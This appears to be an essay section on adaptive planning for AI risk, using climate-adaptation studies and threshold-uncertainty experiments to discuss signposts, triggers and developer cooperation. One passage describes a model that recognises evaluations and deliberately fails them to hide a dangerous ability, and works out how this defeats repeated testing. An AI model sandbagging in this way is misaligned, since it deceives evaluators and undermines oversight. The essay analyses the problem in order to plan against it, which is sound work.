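Some losses in AI are harder to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, so a later decision to restrict that model would have little effect. Governments can also withdraw an option. A US executive order of October 2023 imposed AI reporting requirements, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Anyone who had planned to use those reports as a signpost would have needed another source.

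These examples call for more preparation, because most of the options exist only until somebody gives them up. A developer can offer a model through its own servers before deciding whether to publish the weights, and keep the previous model running so that customers can return to it. Lawmakers can also leave room for changes. Kolt and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, but officials can alter some key provisions through secondary rules and standards. The Act does not specify what information should lead them to do so, which leaves a planner with an available action but no trigger for it. Kolt and colleagues don't think this omission is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every case also have limits.

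### Finding somebody to act

Many climate plans fail at the step from planning to action. Wise and colleagues reviewed research on adaptation and found many assessments of vulnerability but limited evidence of action. The action they did find often followed an extreme event. By June 2012, the world's least developed countries had completed 47 national adaptation programmes, but few had been put into practice, and it remained unclear who would carry them out.

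An AI developer has more direct control than most of these governments. It can withhold a model on the day a test gives a worrying result, whereas the Environment Agency must persuade landowners to raise their walls. But the developer cannot stop a competitor from releasing a similar model, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for not unilaterally following the recommendations it makes for the industry.

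Governments can restrict several companies at once. Mengesha cites the International Health Regulations as a reason to start building shared rules early. The regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within fixed times, but many countries still lack the capacity to meet all the requirements. Such arrangements make it possible to act on a shared signal, but whether competing developers would honour them depends on their incentives.

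### When the people being measured respond

London's limit on barrier closures does not affect how fast the sea rises, but people do respond to limits, as the Dutch water company's engineers did when they split up their orders. The Army had to consider rivals who would stage or hide a weapons test. In this respect, AI planning is closer to the Army's problem than to flood defence.

Kolt and colleagues describe a related effect called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. Algorithms that estimate house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then enter the next estimates. A capability trigger could have a similar effect on developers. If crossing it would delay a profitable release, a company has reason to test with weaker software, postpone the test, or argue for a different threshold. This incentive grows with the cost of the triggered action.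 A company might also build the safeguards early so that it can release on time, which is what those who set the trigger would hope for.

Competitors can respond to another company's trigger. Mengesha notes that a rule Anthropic has described lets a developer lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. Mengesha considers this the right kind of transparent, conditional rule, but one that relaxes commitments. One company's failure to apply safeguards could then weaken protection at several others. Rivals might also invest more in the same methods if a company announced that AI had doubled the pace of research.

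The models may also cause errors, because a model that can recognise an evaluation could hide an ability during the test and use it afterwards. For example, a test might normally detect a dangerous ability 90 percent of the time. If the model recognises half of its evaluations and deliberately fails them, the test detects the ability only 45 percent of the time, and the chance of missed adaptation rises from 10 to 55 percent.

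Repeating the test would not solve this. With ordinary independent errors, the chance that three tests all miss the ability is only 0.1 percent. If the model recognises either all three tests or none of them, the chance stays at about 50 percent. Raso and colleagues could make their flood signposts more reliable by averaging over more tide gauges, because storms don't behave differently when they are measured. AI evaluators need different kinds of evidence, such as tests that closely resemble ordinary use, studies of a model's internal workings, and records of what it does after release. They can also track things a model has little chance to influence, such as the computing power used to train it.

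Capability signposts are still useful, because a high score shows that a model has an ability unless it just learned the answers. A low score is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, so a trigger meant to catch dangerous models should rely less on low scores than on high ones.

### When nobody knows where the catastrophe begins

Shared triggers raise another problem, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied in the laboratory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

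When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten reached it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups bought 77 chips on average. Only one group bought more than 100, and it had a 7 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Students in the groups with the uncertain threshold had proposed higher targets than those who knew the threshold, then contributed about half as much.

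Mengesha writes that uncertainty about either the location or the consequences of a threshold makes cooperation collapse. Barrett and Dannenberg found this effect only for uncertainty about the location.

In a second paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Suppose everyone else is contributing enough to reach the top of the range. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, which is its price minus the €0.05 it would have paid back. If the range is 20 chips wide, holding back raises the chance of the loss by one twentieth, at an expected cost of €0.75. The player therefore gains by holding back. If the range is 10 chips wide, the expected cost is €1.50 and it pays to contribute. The dividing line is:

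Widest tolerable range = loss ÷ (price of a chip − its return to the buyer) = 15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

The results for 500 students changed sharply on either side of this line.

| Range of the threshold | Width | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | none | 55% |
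| 135–165 | 30 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | none | 18% |

The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those in the 2012 paper, so they probably come from the same groups. The three rows between them are the new evidence.

An early signal might rescue cooperation by narrowing the range. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six, who contributed over ten rounds. The threshold was either $120 or anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some of the groups facing the wide range learned that it had narrowed. The researchers then counted how many groups had contributed at least $120:

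- 90 percent of groups that knew the threshold throughout
- 30 percent of groups that received no warning
- 40 percent of groups told that the threshold lay between $84 and $156
- 70 percent of groups told that it lay between $108 and $132

There were only ten groups of each kind, and the difference between 30 and 70 percent was not statistically significant. But the precise warning significantly increased contributions in the second half of the game.

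Warnings about AI may also show that danger is closer than people thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a larger experiment with 750 people, Hurlstone, White and Newell told some groups halfway through that they would need about 150 tokens instead of about 100. These groups contributed more, but even with a precise warning only 36 percent reached 150. That was not significantly different from the 28 percent among groups that had faced an uncertain threshold around 150 from the start. Even among groups that knew the exact threshold from the start, only 64 percent reached it. Uncertainty did not reduce contributions when the threshold averaged 100, so its effect depends on how much people must contribute and how wide the range is.

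### What the experiments imply for AI developers

AI developers do not know at what level of AI ability a catastrophe becomes likely, so fear of that point is a weak basis for a shared trigger. They could instead agree on an artificial line whose position everyone knows, such as a particular score in a test run by an outside evaluator. But a developer that crossed it would face a penalty only if somebody imposed one, whereas a student whose group missed the threshold lost €15 automatically.

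Barrett and Dannenberg draw the same conclusion for climate negotiations. They point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries outside the agreement. For AI, cloud providers might deny computing power to a developer that ignored the trigger, or the developer might forfeit one of the bonds Mengesha proposes. Either penalty would require a more precise measurement than METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

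The formula also gives a reason for optimism. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, the widest tolerable range would double to about 32 chips, and even groups facing a threshold between 135 and 165 would have reason to cooperate. An AI catastrophe could be far worse than any loss in a laboratory, so developers might cooperate despite great uncertainty. However, the larger loss encourages cooperation only if each developer believes that the loss is real and that its own restraint would help prevent it. A company that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, or expects its rivals to continue regardless, has much less to gain by holding back.

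The players were also equals who had little to gain by contributing less than the others, whereas an AI company can gain a large market by moving first. The experiments are good evidence that vague thresholds make cooperation harder, but AI developers cannot learn from them how precise a trigger must be.

In both experiments by Hurlstone and colleagues, the pledges people made halfway through predicted their contributions better than their first pledges did. Developers who file responses in a registry should therefore have to renew them after every important signal.

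### Do adaptive plans do better than static ones?

We can't tell from the real cases whether adaptive plans do better than static ones, because none had a static plan running alongside. Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning*, looked for other kinds of evidence by comparing planning research with medical research. They liken computer simulations to animal studies, games with real decision-makers to laboratory tests on cells, and case studies of successful plans to natural experiments. They give no equivalent for clinical trials, only a question mark.

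They then compared a static master plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with an adaptive plan across a wide range of simulated futures. The adaptive plan produced less varied results and exposed the airport to fewer bad outcomes, without giving up much in the good ones. In a later Schiphol study, *Dynamic adaptive policies*, Yzer, Walker and colleagues (2014) found what they called a first indication that an adaptive policy also had a better balance of costs and benefits. Both studies concern one airport, and several of the researchers had helped develop the adaptive approach they were testing.

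Other simulations compare adaptive methods with one another. *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) applied both methods to an imaginary stretch of river based on the Waal, a branch of the Rhine. In robust decision making, analysts use exploratory modelling to find the conditions in which a plan fails, then revise the plan. The method also shows trade-offs clearly, but gives little guidance on how to fix the weaknesses it finds. Pathways provide a natural way to fix them. Kwakkel and colleagues concluded that the methods complement each other.

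They also describe a rule for combining the methods that could help AI planners. If the same uncertain factor appears in every group of futures where a plan fails, planners should deal with it now. If it appears in only one, they can monitor it and prepare a response. For example, a safety plan that failed in every simulation where thieves stole model weights would need better security immediately, whatever its signposts showed.

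Simulations of this kind leave out much of what went wrong in practice. A simulated airport is programmed to carry out each triggered action, while the councils in Hawke's Bay had not agreed who would pay for the first step. A simulated static plan may also stay fixed when its real owners would improvise, which would exaggerate the adaptive plan's advantage. The results depend on which futures the analysts include, and a surprise they did not imagine counts against neither plan. The Schiphol and Waal studies do not test what happens when a developer or a model changes its behaviour because of the trigger.

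AI safety could supply some of the missing evidence, because its plans run for years instead of decades. A funder that supports 20 similar research groups could ask ten, chosen at random, to write signposts and triggers into their three-year plans, and let the other ten plan as usual. Independent reviewers could then compare how soon each group noticed a failed assumption, how long it took to respond, and how much work it had to abandon. A trial this small would detect only large differences, and it could not show whether triggers prevent rare catastrophes. But it would provide the competing plans that Dewar and colleagues said a fair test needs.
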